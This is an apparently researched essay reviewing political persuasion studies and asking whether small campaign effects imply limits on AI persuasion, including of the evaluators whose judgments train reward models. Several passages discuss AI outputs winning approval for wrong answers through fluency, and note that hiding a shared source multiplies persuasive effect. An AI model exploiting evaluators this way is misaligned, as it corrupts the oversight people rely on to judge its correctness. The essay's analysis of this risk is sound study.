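# Small persuasion effects in politics and the limits of AI persuasion

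## The question and how persuasion is measured

Social scientists have studied for about a century how much messages change what people think and do. These messages include campaign advertisements, canvassers' visits, news broadcasts and, more recently, text written by AI systems. Researchers repeatedly find that when two well-known parties contest a general election, advertising and canvassing change very few people's choice of candidate. Some people draw a much wider conclusion. They reason that if professionals with huge budgets can barely move voters, human minds must limit what any persuader can achieve, including a very capable AI.

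*How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026) reports figures from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact showing that US political advertisers spent more than $12 billion in the 2025–26 election cycle, 8 percent more than in the 2024 cycle. People have long doubted how much such spending achieves. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of the field, describes two famous studies, published in 1944 and 1954, that followed voters through presidential campaigns. After months of intense campaigning, most voters held their original views more firmly, and very few had switched party.

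People often revise a factual belief after one correction. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), corrected people's beliefs in conversation. Some participants first read a short message implying that the chatbot favoured the opposing party. The message reduced the correction's effect by 28 percent, so most of the effect remained.

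It matters for AI development which of these cases a person judging an AI's answer resembles, because developers train many AI systems on the judgments of evaluators, who rate or compare AI outputs. An evaluator typically sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer uses a large number of these choices to train a reward model, a second AI model that scores outputs by predicting which ones evaluators would prefer. The developer then trains the original AI to produce outputs that score well.

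Some tasks come with an automatic check, such as a test that a piece of code must pass. Without one, training relies mainly on the evaluator's judgment to favor true answers. If evaluators regularly prefer a fluent wrong answer to a halting correct one, the reward model learns to score fluency above correctness, and training then pushes the AI in that direction, even if nobody intends it. An evaluator who is hard to persuade would be a safeguard against this, so people who believe in a general limit on persuasion sometimes extend it to evaluators.

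### Persuasive effect and persuasion rate

Spending totals and election results cannot show how well persuasion works, because they don't include a comparable group of voters who never saw the advertisements. Republicans spent $5.51 billion on the 2026 midterms against the Democrats' $5.11 billion and lost badly. In response, Digiday's *The midterm elections offer a window into media buying for '28* asked whether political advertising still works as it used to. But the Republican president's approval was falling during the campaign, and his party might have lost by more without the advertisements.

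The persuasive effect of a message is the difference in average opinion or choice between people exposed to it and a comparable group not exposed. Researchers usually give it in percentage points, and the most reliable way to get comparable groups is to assign people at random. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 5,198 people to three groups in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. One group watched an unrelated video, another watched a teacher argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay, and the third discussed the policy with a chatbot that argued for it. The teacher and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 points compared with the unrelated video.

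Those participants had agreed to take a survey and were shown the message, but a campaign can't guarantee that voters will see its message. Chen and colleagues borrow the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. A voter must receive a message before accepting it. An effect measured across a whole town combines the two steps, so a persuasive leaflet that few people open can have the same measured effect as a weaker one that most people read.

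The persuasion rate tries to separate them. It is the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, whose choice the message changed:

**persuasion rate = (difference in outcome ÷ difference in exposure) ÷ share not already convinced**

The two differences are between the campaign's targeted group and the comparison group. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give an example with leaflets urging people to vote. Turnout in the targeted group rises by only 1 percentage point, but only 10 percent of that group received a leaflet, and 80 percent of people would have voted anyway. Dividing 0.01 by 0.10 gives 0.10, and dividing that by 0.20, the share who would not otherwise have voted, gives a persuasion rate of 0.50, or 50 percent. In a targeted group of 1,000, 100 people receive a leaflet, 80 of them would have voted anyway, and the leaflet persuades 10 of the other 20.

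A persuasive effect can be small because the message reached few people, or because most of those it reached already agreed, so a small effect alone does not show that the audience is stubborn.

The persuasion rate also has weaknesses. In *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, Jun and Lee (2024) sort the people who receive a message into those who would have done what it asks anyway, those who do it only because of the message, and those who won't do it either way. These groups cover everyone only if the message drives nobody in the opposite direction, an assumption they call "no backlash". If a message reaches 100 people, wins over six and repels five, the persuasive effect is 1 point even though eleven people changed their minds. A persuasion rate computed from that 1 point understates how many people the message won over.

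Other errors can instead make the persuasion rate too high. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's formula assumes that exposure is random and that the message works equally well on everyone, but people choose what they watch and read. In an earlier paper, *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, Jun and Lee show that the usual calculation generally fails to recover the true causal rate and often overstates it. Published persuasion rates are useful for comparing very different studies on one scale, but a gap of a few points between two of them means little.

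### What a ceiling could limit

A ceiling is a limit on opinion change that comes from the audience, so a better persuader could not exceed it. People who argue that one exists do not always specify what it limits, and the answer affects what evidence they would need.

What voters already know might limit the effect of a single message. A voter who has known a party for thirty years has a lot to weigh against a thirty-second advertisement, however good it is. An experiment that shows people one message and then questions them tests this directly, but it cannot measure the effect of the two-hundredth message.

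A stronger claim is that even years of hearing one side would shift people's views only by a limited amount. Testing this requires comparing an audience that heard mostly one side for a long time with a similar audience that did not. Few experiments can run long enough to create such audiences.

Persuasion can also be measured as the net change in opinion when rival messages compete. For example, two campaigns might each gain five points if the other stayed silent, but leave the result unchanged when both run. An observer who sees no movement may conclude that voters cannot be persuaded, even though neither campaign has come near the limit of how far it could move its audience. Real messages could well cancel out in a similar way. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a review that pools experiments on public support for policies, finds that evidence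 of a policy's failure lowers support about as much as evidence of its success raises it. According to the same review, existing studies do not allow an estimate of what happens when such messages compete in real life.

Both parties spent months trying to reach the voters in the 1944 and 1954 studies during presidential campaigns. The voters' steadiness is therefore evidence about the net effect of rival campaigns, but much weaker evidence about what either party could have achieved unopposed.

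An evaluator comparing two AI answers also sees rivals in a sense, though the answers often come from the same system and neither is written to point out the other's mistakes.

### Votes, attitudes, beliefs and ratings

Studies of persuasion also differ in what they count as success, and arguments about AI often move between four outcomes without notice.

Vote choice is which candidate or party a person picks. Getting a committed supporter to vote for the other side is a different task from raising turnout, which is whether people vote at all and responds far more readily. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report that door-to-door canvassing in New Haven in 1998 had a persuasion rate of 15.6 percent for turnout, and they remark on how malleable the decision to vote is, at least in local elections.

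A policy attitude is a person's support for or opposition to a policy, such as a higher minimum wage. Researchers usually measure it on an agreement scale right after people receive the message. The 13-point shift on college fees was a change in a policy attitude. It does not imply a 13-point shift in an election, where voters weigh that policy against party, candidate and everything else.

Factual beliefs concern what is true, such as whether crime rose last year. These beliefs can be wrong, and a good source can show it. Someone may accept the correction and still keep the policy attitude and the vote that went with the old belief.

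The fourth outcome is an evaluator's rating of an output, either a choice between two answers or a score for one. The answer is usually new to the evaluators, and they have no earlier verdict on it to defend. Reading it is their job, so there is no difficulty in reaching them. But they have been asked to look for faults, which few people do when watching an advertisement.

Results do carry over between some of these outcomes. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* examined 317 studies that compared versions of a message, and found that the advantage of one version over another was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A campaign can therefore learn something about behaviour from a survey of attitudes. But because the studies compared versions of a message with each other, they do not establish that a message that moves attitudes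 by 13 points will move votes by a similar amount. The paper also did not include ratings of the message itself among the outcomes it compared.

### Seeming persuasive and being persuasive

People's judgments of how persuasive a message is are a poor guide to how much it persuades anyone, though collecting them would be far cheaper than running an experiment. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, took 172 real campaign messages on 21 issues and measured each one's persuasive effect in a randomised survey experiment. They then asked 1,524 people who work in politics and 21,247 members of the public to predict which messages had worked best. Both groups did barely better than chance. Neither experience nor expertise in the issue helped the professionals, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better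 than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

A contrary result comes from research on people's own reactions to messages, rather than their predictions of other people's. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* pooled 40 correlations between how effective people found a message and their attitude towards what it advocated. The average correlation was 0.41, which is moderately strong, and the paper concludes that such judgments are valuable for planning campaigns.

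That conclusion does not follow, because the correlation may reflect differences between readers rather than between messages. Some people give high marks and also change their minds easily. Suppose three readers give message A marks of 9, 7 and 5 and move by 8, 6 and 4 points. Three others give message B marks of 8, 6 and 4 and move by 9, 7 and 5 points. Across all six readers, the correlation between marks and movement is 0.83. Yet A has the higher average mark and moves people less than B, so anyone choosing by marks would pick the less persuasive message.

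AI developers have relied on ratings of how persuasive a text seems. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for basing its 2024 assessment of the persuasion risk from its o1 model mainly on such ratings, with little experimental evidence of changed attitudes. They think this could make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured both perceived persuasiveness and opinion change in the same 24 people. Each participant had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against an opinion they held. In two of the four, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size from a headset, but the researchers told participants about the sensing only halfway through the experiment. Participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive after that, while the movement of their opinions towards its position showed no detectable difference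 between the two halves. With 24 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and because the announcement always came at the midpoint, tiredness might explain the lower ratings. However, the chatbot did better on both measures when it had the sensor data.

An evaluator's choice between two answers is more like a rating of how persuasive a message seems than a measure of how much it changes someone's views. The choice records which answer seemed better, and a reward model trained on such choices learns to predict what will seem better to evaluators. A small persuasive effect on voters therefore doesn't directly measure how easily a polished answer wins a comparison. The two are still related, because an evaluator who approves a wrong answer in good faith has usually come to believe it, at least while rating it.

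## The argument that settled views limit any persuader

The ceiling argument runs from small campaign effects to a limit on what AI can make people believe or approve, and people who make it often skip some of the steps. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. Skilled and well-funded persuaders barely change how people vote in contested general elections.
2. The limit lies in the audience. Most voters have settled views, meaning opinions backed by so much earlier information, or by such strong party loyalty, that one new message carries little weight. A better persuader would therefore do little better.
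3. AI systems face the same audience, and a settled view is no easier to move because a machine wrote the message.
4. Evaluators are that kind of audience too, so they are just as hard to talk into approving something false.

If all four premises hold, a very capable AI could shift public opinion only slightly, and it could not win much approval for wrong answers by arguing for them well. Nearly all the research bears on the first premise. Someone can accept that campaigns fail and still doubt that the audience is the reason, or that an evaluator comparing two answers resembles a voter shortly before an election.

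### The 1940 panel and minimal effects

The finding goes back to the earlier of the two classic voter studies, which covered the 1940 presidential election. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet interviewed a panel of about 600 people in Erie County, Ohio, every month from May to November. Pollsters normally questioned a new sample each time, so they could measure changes in the totals but not see which individuals had changed. Because the researchers returned to the same people, they could see who had switched and ask them why.

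*The People's Choice* (1944) reported that only about 8 percent of the panel switched from one party to the other between May and October. About half had already chosen a party in May and stayed with it. Many of the undecided eventually chose the party that their religion, income and place of residence would have predicted. The people who followed the campaign most closely had mostly made up their minds already.

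Joseph Klapper argued in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960) that mass media mostly reinforce what audiences already think. In his account, people pick messages they expect to agree with, interpret the others to suit themselves, forget much of what doesn't fit, and talk things over with friends who share their views. He made an exception for new issues, on which people have no opinion to defend. Political scientists came to call his position the "minimal effects" view.

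It later fell out of favour. Kalla and Broockman (2017) note in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* that nearly every recent review of the field had rejected it. But they point out that most of the contrary evidence came from studies without random assignment, from primaries, or from experiments that measured opinion long before anyone voted.

### Forty-nine studies of campaign contact

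Kalla and Broockman collected every public study they could find of American campaigns' mail, phone calls, canvassing, leaflets, and television and online advertising. They kept the forty that used random assignment or a credible substitute, such as a natural experiment, in which an accident of geography, technology or timing decides who receives the message. Where the data allowed, they calculated the effect on voters the campaign reached, so unanswered doors and wrong phone numbers are not the main reason the results are small.

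For contact within two months of a general election, the average persuasive effect was 0.13 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true averages that fit the data, ran from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman translate this as one vote gained for every 800 voters contacted, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. Only two of the 29 estimates were statistically significant, about as many as they would expect from chance and journals' mild preference for positive results. The experiments that randomly assigned whole precincts and did not rely on surveys had an average effect of −0.02 points, so voters hiding a change of mind from pollsters can't explain the result.

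The evidence was most limited on personal contact. Research on turnout suggests that a conversation works better than a letter, but the eight existing studies of canvassing and phone calls near an election found an average effect of −2 points, with a standard error of 1.7. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about five points to a gain of about one.

Kalla and Broockman ran nine new studies, seven of them randomised experiments, in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a national canvassing organisation. Working America first invited voters by mail to take online surveys with dozens of questions on politics, society and culture, so that few would connect the surveys with a later visit. Canvassers then knocked on the doors of those who had signed up. Once a voter had answered and given their name, the canvasser followed either a persuasion script or a placebo script. In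 the persuasion script, the canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter and then explained the candidates' records on it. Both groups later received a follow-up survey. They were comparable because both consisted of people who had come to the door, and everyone in the persuasion group had received the message.

Four of the experiments measured opinion in the last two months of the 2016 campaign. Their pooled effect was −0.005 standard deviations. In an evenly split race, that is a shift of about a quarter of a percentage point away from the side the message supported, with a margin of error of about two points. When Kalla and Broockman combined their new studies with the older ones, the average effect of personal contact near a general election was 0.58 points (−0.50 to 1.66). For mail, advertising and other impersonal contact, it was 0.28 points (−0.27 to 0.83).

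Zero is therefore a best estimate with some uncertainty. A doorstep conversation might still win one vote in sixty, which would be useful to a campaign in a close race, but it almost certainly doesn't win one in ten.

### Where the same methods worked

Working America's canvassers were able to persuade voters in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary. A visit raised support for the endorsed candidate by about 11 points a week later. In the last week of the campaign, the estimated effect was still nine points, but it was too imprecise to rule out zero.

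Other studies also find larger effects when no party label separates the choices. On ballot measures, where people vote directly on a policy, 23 estimates average 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. The evidence from primaries is less certain than Kalla and Broockman suggest. They describe clear and significant effects, but they plot an average of 4.5 points with an interval from −1.4 to 10.4. That average also combines very different campaign methods, from automated phone calls (0.4 points) to candidates knocking on doors themselves (42 points, with a huge margin of error).

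In general elections, Kalla and Broockman found effects in two circumstances. One was when voters were contacted long before election day and their opinions were measured soon after the contact. Eleven such estimates average 2.1 points (−0.2 to 4.5). Excluding one experiment, which tried seven media and found no clear effect from any, raises the average to 3.2 (1.3 to 5.0). Four studies also tracked what happened later. The table gives each persuasive effect in percentage points, with its standard error in brackets. The true effect usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

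| Contact and race | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured near the election | Contact near the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 (1.0) | −0.7 (2.1) | 1.6 (2.2) |
| Television, state governor | 5.4 (1.7) | −0.2 (1.4) | 1.2 (1.8) |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate seat | 5.9 (2.4) | −0.2 (3.0) | −0.8 (2.1) |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | 5.8 (2.4) | 1.9 (3.4) | not measured |

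Some of the late figures are imprecise, but the pattern is the same in every row. The television effect was gone within a week. A single contact in the summer did shift these voters, but the shift didn't last until they voted, and the same contact near the election had no clear effect.

The other circumstance was an unusual candidate combined with very careful targeting. In Oregon in 2008, a pro-choice group surveyed voters before a Senate election and picked out those who supported abortion rights. Many did not know that the Republican senator's record on abortion was mixed. Mail explaining this moved their votes by 3.9 points (1.2 to 6.6). In 2016, Working America similarly used its early experiments to find the voters who responded, then sent canvassers to people like them. Kalla and Broockman estimate that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential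 race than targeting by polls and intuition would have. That estimate is less secure than the experiments, because it compares changes among voters canvassers reached with changes among voters they did not reach, without random assignment. Kalla and Broockman warn that all the late effects could be flukes.

These exceptions narrow the ceiling argument without refuting it. Its defenders can reply that the ceiling exists only where views are settled, and that a Democrat choosing among several Democrats for mayor has no settled view. This reply is fair, but it makes the fourth premise harder to defend. Evaluators would be protected only if they had settled views about the answers they rate, and the campaign experiments provide no evidence on whether they do.

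### Experiments on advertising

Kalla and Broockman had little evidence on television and online advertising, where campaigns spend much of their money. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reported 59 experiments from the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, the polling firm YouGov recruited a new national sample. Some participants watched one or two of that week's prominent campaign advertisements, and others watched one for car insurance. The experiments included about 34,000 people and tested 49 advertisements.

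The advertisements moved people's opinion of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.020. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, so the true average probably lies between about −0.7 and 2.1. The conditions favored the advertisements, since participants watched them as part of a survey and answered questions straight afterwards. In a Yale press release, *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), Coppock said that effects this small could still decide a close election.

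Coppock and colleagues also studied the primary season but did not find the larger effects that Kalla and Broockman report for primaries. General election advertisements changed opinions of candidates slightly more than primary advertisements did, though the difference was not statistically significant. One of their two estimates for voting intentions suggests that effects shrank by about 0.9 points a month as the campaign went on, which fits the fading that Kalla and Broockman found.

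Persuasion effects are somewhat larger in campaigns' own tests. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses the complete archive of advertising experiments that 51 Democratic and left-leaning campaigns ran through a company called Swayable in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. Because the archive includes tests with disappointing results, selective publication could not distort the averages.

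In races below the presidency, the average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 points in 2018 and 1.2 points in 2020, compared with 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Participants answered immediately after viewing, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects when the same advertisements run in the field.

All of these experiments test one contact or a few advertisements at a time, so at most they show the limit of what a single message can do. Kalla and Broockman concede that many effects too small to detect could add up over a whole campaign. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that. For the six weeks before the 2020 US election, the platforms replaced every political advertisement in the feeds of randomly chosen participants with a non-political one. The study included 36,906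 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in the research but could not block publication of the results.

Facebook users in the comparison group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week, although half saw about nine or fewer. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on any of nine main outcomes, including political knowledge, hostility between the parties, turnout and vote choice. The confidence intervals rule out changes in Donald Trump's favourability of more than 0.024 standard deviations.

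Allcott and colleagues say they can rule out effects on vote choice of more than 0.027 "percentage points", but the actual limit seems to be looser. They coded a Biden vote as −1 and a Trump vote as 1, and the number appears to be in those units. If so, it means a change of 2.7 points in the margin between the candidates, which would happen if about 1.4 percent of people switched sides. Effects of that size could decide a close state.

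The experiment is also better evidence of what online campaigns achieved than of what they could have achieved with opponents and undecided voters. Campaigns aimed most presidential advertisements at their own supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than people who had made up their minds. Of the presidential advertisements that Facebook users saw, 46 percent asked for donations and only 26 percent tried to persuade. By Allcott and colleagues' figures, the average user in the comparison group saw about 21 presidential advertisements meant to persuade over the six weeks, many of them from a party the user already supported.

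Small effects can also be worth paying for. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers calculate that an extra $1,000 of this online advertising gained a party at most 30 net votes. The true number may be zero, but earlier research puts television at about six votes per $1,000, so the data do not rule out that online advertising was better value.

### Can an average of zero hide large effects?

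The oldest objection to minimal effects is that rival campaigns cancel each other out. This is a serious problem for the 1940 panel, but Kalla and Broockman reply that it does not apply to randomised experiments. A rival campaign doesn't know which voters a canvasser has visited, so it cannot aim its answers only at them. If the visit had moved people by five points, visited voters would have differed from the others by five points, however many opposing advertisements both groups had seen. The reply works only for what they measured, the effect of one more contact when both sides are already campaigning. The same conversation might do far more for voters who have heard nothing else.

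Voters might also move in opposite directions. Kalla and Broockman found a clear case in North Carolina, where Working America's canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use, which the flyers said had cost the state billions of dollars. The flyers appeared to move Black voters towards the Democratic challenger and white voters away from him. Working America had not foreseen this, and it removed many white voters from its lists.

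That case seems to be unusual. Across the new canvassing studies, Kalla and Broockman found no groups that were reliably easier to persuade. Self-described independents were no easier to persuade than partisans. Coppock and colleagues designed their experiments to look for hidden differences, comparing Democrats, Republicans and independents, swing states and safe ones, attacks and positive messages, and advertisements from candidates and from outside groups. They found only small differences. They also note that researchers could easily have concluded otherwise. If journals had published only the statistically significant results on candidate favourability, readers would have seen four experiments out of 59, three of them with effects in the wrong direction, and could have invented a theory to explain each.

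Such comparisons only detect differences between groups that researchers think to compare. If an advertisement wins over one Democrat and puts off another equally, the average effect on the two is zero, and neither change shows up in a comparison between parties. The experiments make large opposing effects between parties unlikely, but they can't rule out opposing effects within a party.

A small average could also mean that the messages were weak. For canvassing, the Philadelphia result partly answers this, because the same staff wrote all of Working America's scripts. For advertising, the best evidence is how much the effects varied between advertisements, since a few excellent ones should stand out if most were poor. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that the true effects had a standard deviation of 1.5 points in the 2018 races, 0.5 points in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.3 points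 in the presidential race. On these estimates, an advertisement two standard deviations better than average would have moved presidential votes by about 1.4 points and votes in the 2018 races by about 5.3 points, when researchers asked people immediately after they saw it.

Campaigns can't easily find those better advertisements in advance. Hewitt and colleagues tested common theories of what makes an advertisement work, such as a negative tone, new facts or ordinary people as speakers, and none predicted persuasiveness very well. Some features that helped in 2018 did not help in 2020. Experiments identify the better advertisements. In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, a campaign does best by spending more than a tenth of its media budget on this testing.

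Within the range of messages that professionals now make, quality matters but does not turn small effects into large ones. The second premise is a stronger claim, that no persuader could do much better. An archive of human advertisements can't establish this, because it contains only what human advertisers thought of trying. Kalla and Broockman leave open whether persuaders could do much better, citing research on turnout in which scholars applied ideas from psychology and got sizable effects from kinds of contact that had once seemed weak.

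### Vigilance as a reason for the limit

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, gives a reason to expect that even a much better persuader would struggle. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are vigilant rather than gullible. Communication lasts only if it benefits the listener as well as the speaker. If early humans had believed whatever they were told, liars would have exploited them until listening did more harm than good, and people would have stopped listening. Because humans still depend heavily on what others tell them, Mercier concludes that they must have evolved ways to distinguish useful messages from harmful ones.

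Mercier describes several ways people check what they are told. They compare a claim with what they already believe and become doubtful when the two don't fit. They weigh arguments, and a good one can lead them to accept a conclusion they would otherwise have rejected. They also keep track of who is competent and whose interests match their own. In his view, someone too tired or distracted to use these checks falls back on what they already thought rather than believing everything. He cites the poor record of election campaigns and of much government propaganda as evidence.

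Mercier applied the same reasoning to AI in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), written with Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation. They considered the fear that generative AI would produce more false content, make it more convincing and tailor it to each reader. They answered that false content is already plentiful and that low demand limits its spread, since most people consume little of it. Better quality would add little, because people who want to deceive can already make convincing material, and readers judge a claim partly by its source. Tailored messages have shown limited effects, and they still have to reach the right people. Simon and Altay took a similar view of elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025).

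Mercier's account supports the second premise better than any campaign experiment does, because it gives a reason for the limit that doesn't depend on who is speaking. But the evolutionary part is less reassuring about AI than about politicians, because natural selection could only fit people's defences to the persuaders they met. Those persuaders were all human, and most had to live among the people they deceived.

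Mercier's account also supports the premise about evaluators less than it first seems to. It holds that vigilant people do change their minds when an argument looks good or when they trust its source. A voter can check a claim about a familiar party against years of memories, but an evaluator reading an answer about an unfamiliar branch of chemistry may have almost nothing to compare it with, and no way of knowing whether the AI is usually right about chemistry. Unless the evaluator looks the answer up, they can only judge how good the AI's argument seems.

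## The argument that the limit comes from campaign conditions

People who make the conditions argument accept that campaigns barely move voters, but they attribute this to the conditions of the campaign. In a contested general election, most voters already know a lot about the two parties, each side counters the other's messages, and few people pay close attention to either. If these conditions cause the small effects, persuasion should work better without them. An AI system talking to one person about an unfamiliar question might face none of these conditions.

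This argument overlaps with the ceiling argument. Both sides can agree that one advertisement will do little to change a settled voter's view, because a strong existing opinion is a feature of the audience. They disagree about what happens on other topics, after many messages, or when the voter has good reason to trust the source.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

The two steps of receiving a message and accepting it come from Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). To be accepted, a message has to pass a test against what the person already holds. Magazinnik (2020), in *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, gives the two rules behind these steps. The more a person engages with an issue, the more likely they are to receive messages about it. And people resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they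 know enough to see the conflict. (Zaller added two more rules, about how people draw on memory when they answer a survey.)

The second rule implies, oddly, that people who follow politics closely can be harder to persuade. Someone who dislikes taxes may accept the case for a new "infrastructure levy" if they don't realise it is a tax or don't know which party proposed it. Someone with the same view who follows politics more closely would notice both and reject the argument.

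The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once received. More attentive people are more likely to receive a message but less likely to accept it. Suppose a party sends a message to three groups of 100 people who all lean against the party. In the least attentive group, 10 people receive it and 6 of those accept it. In the middle group, 50 receive it and 15 accept it. In the most attentive group, 90 receive it, but they recognise it as the other side's message and only 5 accept it. The message therefore changes the most minds in the middle group.

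The voters a campaign reaches most easily are the ones best able to resist it, so a campaign can achieve very little without coming near any general limit on persuasion. A persuader who could get the full attention of people who know little about the subject would avoid the problems of both reach and resistance.

The first step of this model has held up better than the second. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) tested both steps in *The RAS Model*, using the 1988 Canadian election, which the parties fought over a proposed free trade agreement with the United States. They used interviews with 3,609 voters, spread over the 47 days of the campaign. They counted voters as having received the parties' messages if they knew where the parties and their leaders stood on closer ties with the US. In the best-informed third of voters, 65 percent knew this, compared with 30 percent in the least-informed third.

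Among voters who had received the messages, however, the better informed were no more likely to follow their existing leanings. Voters who leaned against the agreement turned against it as the campaign went on, regardless of how much they knew about politics. The estimated chance of supporting it fell by 66 percentage points for the least informed of these voters and by 55 for the best informed.

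Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that when an issue dominates a campaign, everyone who hears the messages can connect them to their own values. If so, resistance depends partly on how much other people are arguing about the issue, and not only on what each voter knows. That fits the conditions argument quite well, since voters don't get this help on a topic that few people are discussing. But they also point out that the model's predictions vary with how intense and how familiar the messages are, and nobody has defined either precisely. A defender of the model can therefore nearly always decide afterwards that the messages were intense or familiar enough, or not enough, to produce the result.

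### How far one message should move a careful person

Zaller's model treats acceptance as yes or no. Another approach asks how far a message should move someone who weighs it sensibly against what they already believe. Bartels (1993), in *Messages Received*, applied Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to opinions about politicians. The opinion held before the message is the prior, and it has a position on a scale and a degree of uncertainty. So does the message. The new opinion is an average of the two positions, in which the more certain one counts for more. The movement is then:

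**shift = gap × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + message variance)**

The gap is the distance between the prior and the position the message supports. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which here measures uncertainty.

A hypothetical voter rates a governor at 40 on a 100-point scale and sees an advertisement that would justify a rating of 70, a gap of 30 points. The advertisement is weak evidence, with a standard deviation of 20 (a variance of 400). If the voter has followed the governor for years, their prior might have a standard deviation of 5 (a variance of 25). The advertisement then moves their rating by 30 × 25 ÷ (25 + 400), or about 1.8 points. A voter who has just moved to the state might have a prior with a standard deviation of 20. The same advertisement moves that voter's rating by 30 × 400 ÷ (400 + 400), or 15 points.

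The formula also covers several messages. The table shows shifts in points for a gap of 30. The messages have a standard deviation of 20 in every row except the last.

| What the person hears | Strong prior (standard deviation 5) | Weak prior (standard deviation 20) |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Ten independent messages | 11.5 | 27.3 |
| Ten messages that share half their error | 3.1 | 19.4 |
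| Two equal and opposite messages | 0 | 0 |
| One more message, after ten from each side | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| One message from a very reliable source (standard deviation 5) | 15.0 | 28.2 |

In this model, a strong prior limits the effect of one weak message but not the effect of long exposure. Ten independent messages move even the long-time resident by 11.5 points, and a hundred would move them by almost 26 of the possible 30. A single message from a source they consider very reliable moves them by 15.

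"Independent" means the messages do not share the same errors. Ten newspapers that reprint one press release provide no more evidence than the press release, so a careful reader should still move by only 1.8 points. If half the variance of each message comes from an error they all share, ten of them move the long-time resident by 3.1 points, and no number of them could move that person by more than about 3.3. Someone studying this audience might easily attribute that limit to people's resistance to persuasion, when it comes from the error the messages share.

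A reader who doesn't know that the ten articles have one source will make the opposite mistake of treating them as independent, and will move by 11.5 points. A persuader can therefore gain a great deal by hiding that many messages come from the same source.

Bartels calls Bayes' rule a useful accounting device, whether or not people really think that way. Opinions may also be more settled than surveys suggest, because random noise in survey answers makes people look more changeable than they are. Bartels analysed interviews with 758 Americans who answered the same questions three times during the 1980 presidential campaign, and estimated that noise accounted for roughly 40 percent of the variation in most of their answers. After correcting for it, he found that earlier opinions were much more stable, and that the new information people absorbed must have been about three times as distinctive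 as researchers had generally supposed. The correction also raised his estimates of how much television news changed opinions, to an average of 3 to 6 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the kind of opinion.

### What rival campaigns do to each other

Political scientists have long attributed small campaign effects to the opposing campaign. *New Perspectives and Evidence on Political Communication and Campaign Effects* argues that visible persuasion is bound to be minimal because most campaigns contain offsetting messages, and that researchers should expect to see it only where one candidate has a significant advantage.

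Volume alone may not provide that advantage. *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion* (Enns 2007) describes a theory of proportional message reception, in which opinion depends on each side's share of the messages rather than on how many a person receives. The Bayesian example works similarly. Suppose 60 percent of messages pull a voter up by 30 points and 40 percent pull the voter down by 30. The average message is then 6 points above the voter's starting position. Even if both sides multiply their spending many times over, the voter will never move by more than 6 points. The balance between the campaigns therefore limits the net change that rival messages can produce.

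Kalla and Broockman are right to reply that both groups in a randomised experiment see the same opposing advertisements, but their reply is incomplete. Rival messages pull voters in opposite directions, and each one also adds to what voters know, which makes them surer of the position they end up in.

Suppose the newcomer with the weak prior hears ten messages from each side. Their rating hasn't moved, but the standard deviation of their opinion has fallen from 20 to about 4.4. An experimenter now sends them one more message, which moves their rating by 1.4 points. The same message would have moved it by 15 points at the start. A randomised experiment would measure the small effect accurately, but it would be wrong to conclude that this person had been hard to persuade all along.

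Other campaign conditions probably reduce effects further. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argue that experiments overstate what campaigns achieve in the field by isolating a message from the noise of real politics and often testing it when voters' party loyalties are not fully active. Their argument shows that campaigns are weak, but it depends on the campaign setting. A persuader with a captive listener on a non-partisan question would not face the problems they describe.

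### A well-known candidate and a less-known one

The Bayesian account and the ceiling argument both predict small effects on voters who know the candidates well. Their predictions differ when voters know one candidate much better than the other, as in the 2020 presidential election. Donald Trump had been president for almost four years, and voters knew less about Joe Biden.

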